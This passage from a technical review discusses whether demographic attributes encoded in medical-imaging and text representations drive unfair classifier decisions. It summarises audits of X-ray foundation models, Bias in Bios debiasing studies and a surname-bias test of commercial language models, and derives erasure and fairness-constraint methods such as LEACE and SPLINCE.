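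*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes testing this link by measuring whether models that encode an attribute more strongly also treat groups less equally. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a more direct test in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, removing the attribute from the features and observing the effect on the classifier.

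The audit used 230,697 X-rays of 60,518 patients from MIMIC-CXR. The 24 attributes were age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 medical conditions taken from diagnosis codes. The classifiers predicted 10 findings, such as effusion and an enlarged heart, from the frozen features of six foundation models. None of these models had been trained on MIMIC-CXR. Four had been trained on everyday images, one on biomedical images with captions, and one on chest X-rays collected elsewhere.

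For each combination of attribute, finding and model, Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier and recorded its AUROC. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts each entry of the representation from the attribute, and subtracted the predicted values. For sex, this means subtracting the women's average representation from each woman's representation, and the men's average from each man's. They trained a new classifier on what remained and used the drop in AUROC to measure how much the prediction depended on the attribute.

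They also calculated the odds ratio for each attribute and finding. This is the odds of the finding among patients with the attribute, divided by the odds among those without it. An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and its logarithm is 0. The table gives the average absolute value of the logarithm across the 10 findings.

| Attribute | Probe's AUROC | Average size of log odds ratio | AUROC lost on removal |
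|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.015 |
| Age | R² of 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.012 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.011 |
| Anaemia | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.009 |
| Race, Black or white | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.0015 |
| Liver disease | 0.71 | 0.11 | under 0.001 |
| Sex | 0.94 | 0.09 | under 0.001 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read and among the least useful for predicting findings. Heart failure was harder to read, but removing it reduced predictive performance the most. Across all 1,440 combinations, the size of the log odds ratio explained 50.6 per cent of the variance in that reduction, and adding the probe's AUROC explained only 0.6 percentage points more. The ranking of attributes was almost identical across the six models, with rank correlations of at least 0.969 between every pair.

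The two-entry example predicts this pattern. Race fits it less well, because its average log odds ratio is slightly larger than that of age, but removing it caused a loss only an eighth as large. Kim and colleagues explain that the associations of race were concentrated in a few findings and came largely through other medical conditions. Larger odds ratios went with larger losses for nine of the ten findings, but a line fitted to nine findings predicted the tenth better than a constant did in only six of the ten cases.

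Part of the relationship comes from how the loss is measured. In the bottom row of the two-entry example, deleting x₁ lowers the AUROC for effusion from 0.94 to 0.92, while subtracting the average for each sex, as Kim and colleagues do, lowers it to 0.79. Because women in that example have more effusion, the subtraction also changes x₂ and so removes some of the evidence for effusion. It would do this even if the representation contained no x₁. Kim and colleagues describe the loss as a statistical dependence and warn that it does not show whether a model relies on the attribute or on correlated features. A large loss for heart failure may mean only that heart failure and the findings look similar on an X-ray.

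A small loss is easier to interpret, because in the simple two-entry example it goes with only slight use of the attribute. Suppose women make up 53 per cent of the sick and 47 per cent of the healthy. The odds ratio is then 1.27, about the typical strength of the associations with race in Kim and colleagues' data. Their procedure would lower the AUROC by 0.0013, close to the loss they measured for race. The original classifier would miss 16.6 per cent of sick men and 15.2 per cent of sick women.

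### When the performance gap remains

Kim and colleagues also tested whether removing the most useful attributes makes performance more equal across groups. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered the overall AUROC by 0.026 but barely changed the differences in AUROC between men and women or between age groups. The average gap widened by 0.0003 (95% confidence interval, 0.0010 narrower to 0.0016 wider).

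The race gap is the highest AUROC among four racial groups minus the lowest, averaged over findings and models. It was 0.069 across nine models, including CheXzero and two others trained on MIMIC-CXR or related data. In the six main models, removing race reduced the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070, while removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation increased it to 0.079. Models that lost more AUROC when race was removed did not consistently have larger gaps, which counts against a simple link between encoded race and unequal performance. DINOv2, one of the models trained on everyday images, tied for the largest loss but had the smallest gap. CheXzero lost only 0.0013 of AUROC but had a gap of 0.059.

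The 0.069 figure partly reflects chance. The difference between the highest and lowest of four estimates is usually above zero even when the classifier performs equally well on every group, especially if some groups are small. The four groups' AUROCs were much closer when averaged over findings, between 0.752 and 0.767. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between groups in how common the findings are and how they appear, along with sampling error.

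The differences were larger at a fixed threshold, where false-positive rates differed by 14 to 17 percentage points between age groups and between racial groups. With a gap of that size, an attacker could use the flag to tell the two most different groups apart among patients without a finding, with a balanced accuracy of 57 to 58.5 per cent. The decisions can therefore reveal something about race even though removing race barely changes the AUROC.

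Kim and colleagues removed only linear information. Afterwards, a small neural network could still predict sex from the features with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with an AUROC of 0.91, so a nonlinear classifier might have used what remained. They repeated the test on five attributes with a nonlinear removal method and got the same ranking, with sex and race at the bottom.

The link between odds ratios and losses was found in data from one Boston hospital, where many patients were in intensive or emergency care. In Stanford data, removing race information also caused almost no loss and the gap persisted, but those data lacked the diagnosis codes needed to test heart failure and the other conditions. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that each hospital calculate its own odds ratios and use them to decide which attributes to examine first. Their main results all concern frozen features and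 might change if the underlying network were retrained.

### When erasure narrows a gap

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, also removed demographic information from X-ray features, but found that one performance gap shrank. They used LEACE to erase sex, race and age jointly from the features of CheXpert X-rays. LEACE changes the features so that linear classifiers can no longer predict these attributes. They then trained small neural networks on the features from before and after erasure.

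They measured underdiagnosis, which is how often the classifier labels a patient with disease as having "no finding". With features from BiomedCLIP, the model trained on biomedical images and captions, the underdiagnosis rate before erasure was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. After erasure the gap was 5.4 points. With features from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points.

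The two-entry example suggests why young patients are at risk of missed diagnoses. Young people have less disease, so a classifier that uses age gives them lower disease scores and misses more of those who are ill. The sick men in the table are missed more often for the same reason. Deleting x₁ in that example would close the gap in missed diagnoses but lower AUROC by 0.019. Askari and Golnari report drops of about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO.

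The improvement may be smaller on RAD-DINO because erasure left more information about age in its features. After erasure, a small neural network could still predict age with an average AUROC of 0.69 from RAD-DINO features, compared with 0.56 from BiomedCLIP features. The classifiers were also small neural networks, so they could use the remaining nonlinear information. This explanation is plausible but untested, as the comparison covers only two sets of features.

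Erasure did not help every group. On BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below the reference group's to 3.5 points above it. The gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the confidence interval included zero. Gaps between men and women were close to zero throughout. The confidence intervals rest on only three repetitions of the experiment, and Askari and Golnari fitted the erasure on all patients, including those in the test set. A hospital would have to apply the erasure to new patients, so its results might be worse.

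Askari and Golnari also report that erasure left "leakage" unchanged. By this they mean whether an attacker can tell that a patient's record was in the classifier's training set, not whether the classifier leaks sex, race or age. For the neural networks on RAD-DINO, the AUROC of this membership attack was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after it. The attack's AUROC depended much more on the kind of classifier and how long it trained. A linear classifier on the same features gave 0.694. These results are not evidence about attribute leakage, because a classifier could conceal who was in its training set and still give women higher scores than men.

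### Comparing the two studies

Both studies find that a strongly encoded attribute may have little effect on predictions. Sex is the clearest example. Removing it barely lowered AUROC in Kim and colleagues' tests, and Askari and Golnari found almost no difference in underdiagnosis between men and women. Age also mattered in both studies. It ranked third of 24 in Kim and colleagues' tests, and the age gap shrank most clearly when Askari and Golnari erased demographic information.

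They appear to disagree about whether removing age makes a classifier fairer, but much of the disagreement may come from how they measure fairness. Kim and colleagues compared AUROCs within each group, and an AUROC does not change if every score in the group rises or falls by the same amount. Underdiagnosis depends on a threshold, so such a shift affects it. In the bottom row of the two-entry example, removing x₁ would close an 18-percentage-point gap in missed diagnoses between men and women, while their AUROCs would be equal before and after.

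The studies also used different patients, classifiers and labels. Kim and colleagues tested linear classifiers on patients in Boston and discarded findings that a radiologist's report did not mention, whereas Askari and Golnari tested neural networks on patients at Stanford and counted unmentioned findings as absent. Separating these explanations would require erasing age from one set of features and measuring the same classifiers' AUROC and missed diagnoses before and after.

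## Audits of classifiers that read text representations

Researchers have compared a text classifier's errors before and after removing an attribute from the representation, and some have also probed the representation at each stage. Many use Bias in Bios (De-Arteaga et al., 2019), a dataset of short biographies scraped from the web and labelled by gender and profession. The task is to predict which of 28 professions a person has from their biography. A recruiter might use such a classifier to search for surgeons, and the results would omit any surgeon it misclassified.

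### The gap in true positive rates

The true positive rate for a profession is the share of its members whom the classifier assigns to it. The gap for profession y is the women's rate minus the men's:

$$G_y=P(\hat Y=y\mid Z=1,\,Y=y)-P(\hat Y=y\mid Z=0,\,Y=y)$$

Here Ŷ is the predicted profession. If the classifier correctly labels 60 per cent of female surgeons and 80 per cent of male surgeons, the gap for surgeons is −0.20. In a plain average over professions, a gap of −0.20 for surgeons and one of 0.20 for nurses would cancel out. Researchers therefore usually square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives 0.20 in this case.

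The gap also measures conditional leakage, which is how much an output reveals about the attribute among people with the same task label. Suppose someone knows that a person is a surgeon and sees whether the classifier labelled them as one. By the earlier formula for decisions, they can guess that person's gender with a balanced accuracy of at most (1 + 0.20)/2, or 60 per cent.

### Deleting gender from the biographies

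In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) tested three representations of 393,423 biographies: word counts, a sum of FastText word vectors, and the output of a frozen BERT model. Their method trains a linear probe for gender, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats. They ran 100 rounds on the word counts, 150 on the word vectors and 300 on the BERT output. The table shows each result before and after deletion.

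| Representation | Accuracy for profession | Gap, all professions | Correlation between gap and share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| FastText vectors | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

The last column shows where the gap comes from. Before deletion, the classifiers were much better at recognising women in professions with many women, and men in professions with many men. The two-entry X-ray example predicts this pattern, because in the training data a sign that someone is a woman is also evidence that she is a nurse rather than a surgeon.

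Deletion roughly halved the gap for FastText and BERT, which is good evidence that the original classifiers were using gender or features correlated with it. It also worked better than removing names and pronouns from the biographies, as De-Arteaga and colleagues had done. After their edit, the gap's correlation with the share of women was still 0.71 for summed word vectors, compared with 0.425 after deletion.

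About half the gap remained. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that hiding gender in the whole dataset doesn't hide it within each profession. They tried to address this by training each probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. The deletion was also only linear. In a separate test on vectors for individual words, it cut a linear probe's accuracy for gender from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 per cent.

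BERT's representation has 768 entries, and 300 rounds delete up to 300 directions. The repaired classifier loses accuracy because some of those directions also help to identify a profession. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, a method designed to limit this loss. It prevents linear classifiers from recovering the sensitive attribute and exactly preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label.

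Ravfogel and colleagues also directly varied the association between attribute and label. They predicted whether tweets were happy or sad, using equal numbers of tweets in African American English and Standard American English. When African American English made up half of the happy tweets, the gap in true positive rates between the dialects was 0.19. When it made up 80 per cent of the happy tweets and 20 per cent of the sad ones, the gap was 0.45. Deleting the dialect information reduced the larger gap to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84 to 67 per cent. Balancing the training data would not have been enough to make the classifier treat the groups alike, because the gap was 0.19 even when dialect and sentiment were not associated.

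### Whether hiding the attribute makes decisions fairer

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, tested whether a classifier treats people more equally when a probe can read less from its representation, as these results might suggest. They compared ordinary training with seven ways of reducing bias on Bias in Bios and the tweet data, running each method five times. They measured the leak by training a neural network to predict the attribute from the classifier's last hidden layer. These are their averages for the biographies.

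| Training method | Accuracy for profession | Gap | Attacker's accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 0.149 | 98.0% |
| Repeated deletion, as above | 82.3% | 0.114 | 97.6% |
| Training against adversaries that predict gender | 81.9% | 0.094 | 88.6% |
| Adding gender to the representation | 83.7% | 0.096 | 100% |
| Adjusting how often each group is sampled | 82.2% | 0.105 | 98.0% |
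| Adjusting the weight of each group's errors | 81.7% | 0.116 | 97.2% |
| Mixing men and women together | 82.1% | 0.157 | 76.3% |
| Mixing men and women within professions | 81.8% | 0.148 | 84.9% |

The mixing methods that Shen and colleagues proposed use contrastive learning to place people of the same profession close together while making men and women hard to tell apart. These methods hid gender best but barely reduced the gap. Adding gender to the representation made gender completely readable, yet produced one of the smallest gaps and the highest accuracy.

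It may seem odd that giving a classifier more information about gender can make it treat men and women more alike. One way this can happen is that the classifier uses gender to correct another feature. Suppose x₁ averages 2 higher for women, and x₂ measures how much a biography says about surgery. Suppose also that female surgeons' biographies say less about it, so that their x₂ averages 0.5 lower than male surgeons'. A classifier with weights (0, 1) ignores x₁ and scores female surgeons 0.5 lower on average. With weights (0.25, 1), the difference is

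$$0.25\times 2-0.5=0$$

Among surgeons, the attribute direction is (2, −0.5). Of the two classifiers, only the one that uses x₁ has a weight vector orthogonal to this direction. Preventing a classifier from using the entry that most clearly records gender can therefore create a gap that the classifier could otherwise have closed.

Repeated deletion hides gender only from linear classifiers. Shen and colleagues' attacker was nonlinear, so its accuracy hardly changed even though the gap fell by about a quarter. A linear probe is the right measure of what a linear classifier can use, but someone deciding whether to publish the representations should use a nonlinear attacker.

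Shen and colleagues report correlations between fairness of the representation and fairness of the decisions of 0.072 for the tweets and −0.222 for the biographies, and conclude that the two are unrelated. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because Shen and colleagues computed them from simulated points, 20,000 for each of five groups of methods, generated from a handful of real runs. The eight averages in the table above give a correlation of −0.58. Leaving out the two mixing methods changes it to 0.34, so a correlation like this depends mostly on which methods the researchers chose to include.

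The individual cases are more convincing. Adding gender to the representation made the decisions more equal, even though the representation then revealed gender completely. Mixing made the representation reveal much less, but the decisions stayed as unequal as before. Hiding the attribute does sometimes make decisions more equal. On the tweets, mixing the groups lowered the attacker's accuracy from 87.9 to 54.2 per cent and the gap from 0.39 to 0.12. Shen and colleagues think their methods work less well when there are many classes, and they found that mixing men and women did better when they cut the number of professions to two.

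### What happens when someone retrains the classifier

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, view probes more favourably. They trained the language model RoBERTa to predict professions from the original biographies and three altered versions. In one version, they removed names and gendered words. In the other two, they balanced the numbers of men and women within each profession, either by dropping biographies (subsampling) or by repeating them (oversampling).

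They used compression to measure how easily a probe could read gender from the representations. Compression is how many times shorter a list of people's genders becomes when the recipient has the representations and a probe that learns from them as the list arrives. A compression of 4 means the list shrinks to a quarter of its original length. Unlike accuracy, compression is higher when the probe needs fewer examples to learn gender.

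They then froze each language model and trained a new final classification layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. The last two columns give the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women.

| Data used to train the language model | Compression of gender | Correlation at first | Correlation with a new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
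| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling appeared to remove more than half of the problem, but most of it came back with the new layer. Orgad and colleagues call such repairs superficial. They found further evidence in a version of RoBERTa that they had not trained on the biographies. Training only a linear classifier on subsampled data gave a correlation of 0.15. The representation could not have changed, so the whole improvement came from the classifier's weights.

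Orgad and colleagues argue that high compression is a sign of a superficial repair. Across their models, compression explained 5 per cent of the variance in the total gap in true positive rates before the classification layers were retrained on the same biased data, and 45 per cent afterwards. Eight of the nine bias measures they tried on this task showed the same kind of increase. This makes sense because the original layers had learned from different data and so differed in how much they used gender. After retraining, the remaining differences came mainly from the representations.

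Compression is a less reliable warning for any single repair. Removing gendered words gave by far the lowest compression, and the new layer restored almost no bias, but the repair had only lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.70, so there was little to restore. With new layers, this model and the subsampled one showed almost equal bias, despite a twofold difference in compression.

Whether retraining matters depends on who controls the classifier. A company that keeps its repaired classifier fixed can judge it by its decisions. This check does not work for a company that supplies representations to others, because its customers will train their own weights, perhaps on biased data. The company also cannot guarantee that every customer's decisions will be fair. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every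 classifier that uses it and every population it might be applied to.

### Why the choice of measurement matters

Compression was a much better predictor in Orgad and colleagues' second task, coreference resolution, or working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. They used WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was busy", to measure the difference in the system's performance between sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and those that don't. Compression explained 82 per cent of the variance in this difference before retraining and 71 per cent afterwards.

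The two probes measured different things. For the biographies, the probe predicted the gender of the person described, which the text often states but a classifier need not use. For coreference, Orgad and colleagues hid the pronoun and trained the probe to predict a profession's stereotypical gender from the word for that profession. That stereotype causes the errors they were counting, so it is unsurprising that the probe's results were correlated with the error counts.

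The data used for the probe matters too. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated a set of Orgad and colleagues' correlation tests but ran the probe on WinoBias instead of the task's own data. The correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). A hospital or recruiter should therefore probe representations of the people its classifier will score, just as it should when estimating the attribute direction.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) reported an earlier, widely cited negative result in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They used the Word Embedding Association Test rather than probes. This test uses cosine similarity to compare, for example, how male and female words relate to words about careers and families. They made word vectors more or less biased, trained coreference and hate speech detection systems with them, and compared the test's results with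 gaps in precision and recall. Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, they found a moderately high correlation in a few conditions and either no correlation or a negative one in most.

A cosine test of this kind can fail to predict a classifier's behaviour for at least two reasons. It depends on Σ, as the earlier section on angles explained, and its word lists may have little to do with the task. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) tested the second reason by taking the word lists from the tasks. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even when the vectors had an association score of zero, there was a difference of about 0.1 in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

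*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 language models and found no dependable correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic metrics, even after correcting for mismatched measures and noisy test data. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) changed the gender bias in the input vectors of a small language model and found that bias in its later behaviour also changed. That experiment supports a causal link in one model, which is compatible with a poor correlation across many models that differ in other ways.

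### Language models that score applicants

When a company uses a commercial language model to rate job applicants, an outside auditor usually can't see the model's representations or weights. The auditor can still ask the model what it associates with a name, and separately test whether changing the name changes the rating. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) did both with Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the country's elite.

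In the association test, eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, received only a surname and divided 100 points among possible levels of university prestige and types of secondary school. The test used ten elite, ten common and ten rare surnames. The rare surnames were included to check that the models were not simply reacting to unusual names. To test decisions, Abdullah X wrote 192 fictional profiles for hiring, university selection, research fellowships and legal aid. Each model scored every profile with an elite surname, with a common surname and without a name.

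All eight models associated elite surnames with high status more strongly than they did rare surnames. Elite surnames scored between 6 points (GPT-5.4 Nano) and 62 points (Gemini 3.6 Flash) higher than common ones. But applicants' scores hardly differed by surname. In five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, Abdullah X could rule out an average difference between elite and common surnames of more than 0.10 standard deviations. The results for GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano were too imprecise to rule out a difference of that size. Llama 4 Maverick favoured elite surnames by 0.095 standard deviations, and its confidence interval only just excluded zero.

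The correlation between association and difference in scores was 0.20 across the eight models. With so few models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the result neither supports nor excludes a strong relationship. A relationship would be hard to detect anyway, because the two groups of applicants received almost the same scores. The better evidence is that Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association and still scored the two groups alike.

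The task may also have made equal treatment easy. In the main test, the prompts stated how much each kind of evidence should count, which left little room for a surname to affect the result. Abdullah X also tested prompts without those weights and found no difference between elite and common surnames that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But the profiles were still short and artificial. Abdullah X cites studies from 2024 that did find bias, in which changing applicants' names changed hiring and salary recommendations for identical qualifications. Some of those patterns depended on the wording of the prompt.

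Qwen 3.7 Max's scores illustrate why an audit needs anonymous profiles. The model scored profiles with elite surnames 2.7 points lower than anonymous ones, those with common surnames 3.3 points lower, and those with rare surnames 5.8 points lower. An auditor who compared only elite surnames with anonymous profiles might have concluded that the model was biased against the elite, but it gave lower scores to profiles with surnames of all three kinds.

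## Making the classifier orthogonal to the attribute

If an audit finds that women and men have different average scores, the hospital can constrain the weights during training, correct the weights of a finished classifier, or change the representation before any classifier uses it. Each sets w · Δ to zero. Constraining or correcting the weights fixes only one classifier, which is enough for a hospital that controls the weights and releases only scores. A company that supplies representations can't control the weights of its customers' classifiers, so it has to change the representation.

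### Constraining the weights during training

Training normally looks for the weights with the lowest loss L(w) on the training data. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, keep this goal but allow only weights for which the covariance between score and attribute stays within a limit c:

$$\min_w L(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (z_i-\bar z)\,w\cdot x_i\right|\le c$$

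This covariance is p(1 − p) w · Δ, where p is the share of women, so setting c to zero makes the weights orthogonal to Δ. If half the patients are women and c is 0.05, the two groups' average scores can differ by at most 0.2.

Logistic regression and support vector machines have convex losses, and this constraint keeps the problem convex, so standard algorithms can find the best solution. A direct limit on the difference in positive rates would not keep it convex. Zafar and colleagues use the covariance as a substitute for the "80 per cent rule", a US guideline that one group's rate of favourable decisions should be at least 80 per cent of the other's. In their tests on census and bank data, a lower c gave more equal rates, but they have no formula relating c to the rates. Unlike the standardised group gap, the covariance also depends on the scale of the scores, so an auditor should judge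 the result by the gap.

The hospital needs to know patients' sex only for training, which helps where the law forbids using it in individual decisions. But rates can become equal in different ways. On the census data, the constrained classifiers gave more women and fewer men a favourable decision. On the bank data, where the protected group was customers aged 25 to 60, they only took favourable decisions away from younger and older customers. Zafar and colleagues therefore also offer a reverse version, which minimises the covariance while limiting the increase in loss. It can set this limit for each person so that nobody loses a favourable decision, but this lowers accuracy more.

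A hospital concerned about missed diagnoses needs a different direction. Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, replace Δ with the difference between the two groups' average representations among people with a positive label, here sick women and sick men. Weights orthogonal to this vector give both groups of sick patients the same average score, but not necessarily the same chance of being flagged. Suppose both groups average 0.5, and the hospital flags scores above zero, which include those of 80 per cent of sick women and 70 per cent of sick men. Coding a flag as +1 and no flag as −1 gives average decisions of 0.6 and 0.4, each 0.1 away from the average score. Donini and colleagues prove that, when the average scores are equal, the gap in true positive rates is at most half the sum of these two differences. Here that limit is 0.1,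 which equals the actual gap.

They also point out that, for a linear classifier, changing the data has the same effect as constraining the weights. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the algebra, which solves the constraint for one weight and substitutes the result into the score. If women average 2 higher on x₁ and 1.2 higher on x₂, the constraint is 2w₁ + 1.2w₂ = 0, so w₁ = −0.6w₂ and the score is

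$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2=w_2\,(x_2-0.6\,x_1)$$

The hospital can replace the two entries with x₂ − 0.6x₁, which has the same average in both groups, and then train the classifier without a constraint. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (2023) applies the same idea when compressing representations. Its method equalises the group means over everyone for demographic parity, or only over people with a positive label for equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates.

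### Correcting finished weights

A hospital that bought its classifier may have the weights but not the training data. The simplest correction subtracts the part of w that points along Δ:

$$w'=w-\frac{w\cdot\Delta}{\Delta\cdot\Delta}\,\Delta$$

For weights (0.6, 0.8) and Δ = (2, 0), this gives (0, 0.8). It is the smallest possible change to the weights, but it can change the scores more than necessary, because it ignores correlations between entries. The smallest change to the scores within each group comes from subtracting a multiple of Σ⁻¹Δ instead:

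$$w'=w-\frac{w\cdot\Delta}{\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$$

In the tilted clouds, where the entries have a correlation of 0.8 within each group, this correction gives the weights (0, 1.28). Within a group, 0.8x₂ is the best linear estimate of x₁, so the correction replaces 0.6x₁ with 0.6 × 0.8x₂ = 0.48x₂. Relative to the group average, a patient's score typically changes by 0.36, compared with 0.6 under the simpler correction. If the hospital had trained the classifier by least squares, retraining it under the constraint would give the same weights, because the squared-error loss rises by the mean squared change in the scores, and this correction makes that change as small as the constraint allows. Both corrections can shift the overall average score, so the hospital should adjust the constant b or choose a new threshold.

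The formulas assume that the hospital knows Δ, but in practice it has to estimate Δ from a sample. In the earlier example with 100 patients per group, the cosine between the estimated and true directions was only about 0.4. For round clouds, the correction removes a share of the gap equal to the square of that cosine, or about 16 per cent. The gap would be exactly zero in the sample used for the estimate, so the correction would appear to have worked. With 4,700 patients per group, the correction would remove about 90 per cent of the gap.

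A hospital with few labelled patients can avoid estimating all of Δ. It can choose in advance a direction v that separates the sexes, such as the weights of a probe trained on public X-rays passed through the same network. It then subtracts just enough of v to cancel the gap:

$$w'=w-\frac{w\cdot\hat\Delta}{v\cdot\hat\Delta}\,v$$

The two dot products with the estimate Δ̂ are differences in average scores, which the hospital can measure much more precisely than the whole vector. With 100 patients per group, the remaining standardised gap would typically be about 0.14, however many entries the vector has. However, a poor choice of v would change the scores more.

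### Why removing a probe's direction takes many rounds

Erasure changes each representation before it is passed to a classifier. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues tested on the biographies, repeatedly trains a linear probe to predict the attribute and removes the probe's direction from the representations, until a new probe does no better than guessing the larger group. Each new weight vector is orthogonal to the earlier ones, and every probe whose direction was removed gives everyone the same score on the final representations.

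One round is usually not enough, because deleting a direction v of length 1 changes the difference between the group means to

$$\Delta-(v\cdot\Delta)\,v$$

This is zero only if v is parallel to Δ, which probe weights usually are not. In the tilted clouds, the best probe has weights (1, −0.8). Deleting that direction leaves only the component along (0.8, 1), which still separates the sexes with an AUROC of 0.75. A second round deletes that component too, which removes all the representation's information about effusion.

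The mean projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues deletes Δ itself. In the same example, it removes x₁ and keeps x₂, whose AUROC for sex is 0.5, so one round is enough. For k groups, the user has to delete at most k − 1 directions, which span the differences between the group means.

*LEACE* (2023) reports an experiment on erasing 18 part-of-speech categories, such as noun and verb, from BERT representations. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 dimensions, and a linear probe still did better than guessing the most common category. Removing the differences between the category means took only 17 dimensions.

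On some tests of word vectors, the iterative method nevertheless seemed to work better than mean projection. In one association test, it reduced the bias score to 0.008, compared with 0.173 for mean projection. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by following mean projection with several random projections, so the better score came from deleting extra dimensions, whether or not they were related to gender.

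### Why equal means are enough

A representation is linearly guarded if no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. *LEACE* proves that this holds exactly when every attribute group has the same mean representation.

Suppose both groups have mean μ, and take any linear predictor w · x + b and convex loss ℓ. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average, so within each group

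$$E\big[\ell(w\cdot x+b,\,z)\mid Z=z\big]\ \ge\ \ell(w\cdot\mu+b,\,z)$$

The right-hand side is the loss from always predicting the constant w · μ + b. Averaging over the groups shows that the linear predictor does no better than this constant.

Now suppose the means differ, and let the loss be squared error. The best constant guess is p, the share of women, and its loss is p(1 − p). Add a small multiple ε of the score along Δ, measured from the overall mean x̄. The loss becomes

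$$p(1-p)-2\varepsilon\,p(1-p)\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2+\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta\cdot x)$$

For a small enough positive ε, the middle term outweighs the last one, so this linear predictor beats the constant. Guardedness therefore requires Δ to be zero. (*LEACE* proves this half with the loss used in logistic regression.)

Multiplying representations by a matrix P therefore guards the attribute if and only if PΔ = 0. Many matrices satisfy this condition, and they differ in how they change the rest of the representation.

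### LEACE: whiten, project, restore

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) chooses the matrix that moves the representations least in average squared distance. Let S be the covariance matrix over all patients, including the difference between the groups.

1. Whiten: subtract the overall mean x̄ and multiply by W = S^(−1/2), which gives the data a variance of 1 in every direction.
2. Project: remove the component along v = WΔ/‖WΔ‖, the attribute direction after whitening.
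3. Restore: multiply by W⁻¹ and add x̄ back.

Together, the steps give

$$x'=x-W^{-1}v\,v^{\top}W\,(x-\bar x)$$

An example in *LEACE* has four data points. Let them be two women at (1, 2) and (−1, 0) and two men at (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The women's mean is (0, 1) and the men's is (0, −1), so Δ = (0, 2) and x̄ = (0, 0). The matrices are

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad W\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.34&-0.45\\-0.45&0.89\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.89&0.45\\0.45&1.34\end{pmatrix}$$

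and v is about (−0.45, 0.89). Whitening moves the woman at (1, 2) to (0.45, 1.34). Her component along v is 1, and subtracting v leaves (0.89, 0.45). Multiplying by W⁻¹ then gives (1, 1). The man at (1, 0) also ends up at (1, 1), and the other two patients both end up at (−1, −1), so nothing in the new representation distinguishes the sexes.

In these data, x₂ is the sum of x₁ and a term for sex. Mean projection sets x₂ to zero, while LEACE replaces it with the best linear estimate from x₁. The average squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE.

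LEACE needs patients' sex to calculate Δ, but not to calculate S or to process new patients. If the hospital also knows each new patient's sex, it can subtract the mean for that sex and add the overall mean, as Kim and colleagues did in their X-ray audit. *LEACE* shows that this gives the smallest change of all.

LEACE can make some representations longer, whereas mean projection cannot. When LEACE was applied at every layer of a language model, the representations in some models grew until the output was unusable. Mixing the LEACE matrix with that of an orthogonal projection, such as mean projection, fixed this. Both matrices send Δ to zero, so the mixture does too.

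### SPLINCE: keeping the covariance with the task label

LEACE takes no account of the task. SPLINCE, the method of Holstege and colleagues, adds a second condition. Let m be the covariance between the representation and the task label, which for a yes-or-no diagnosis is proportional to the difference between the means of the sick and the healthy. SPLINCE requires

$$P\Delta=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad Pm=m$$

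and chooses the matrix that meets both conditions with the smallest average change. This is possible only if m and Δ are not parallel.

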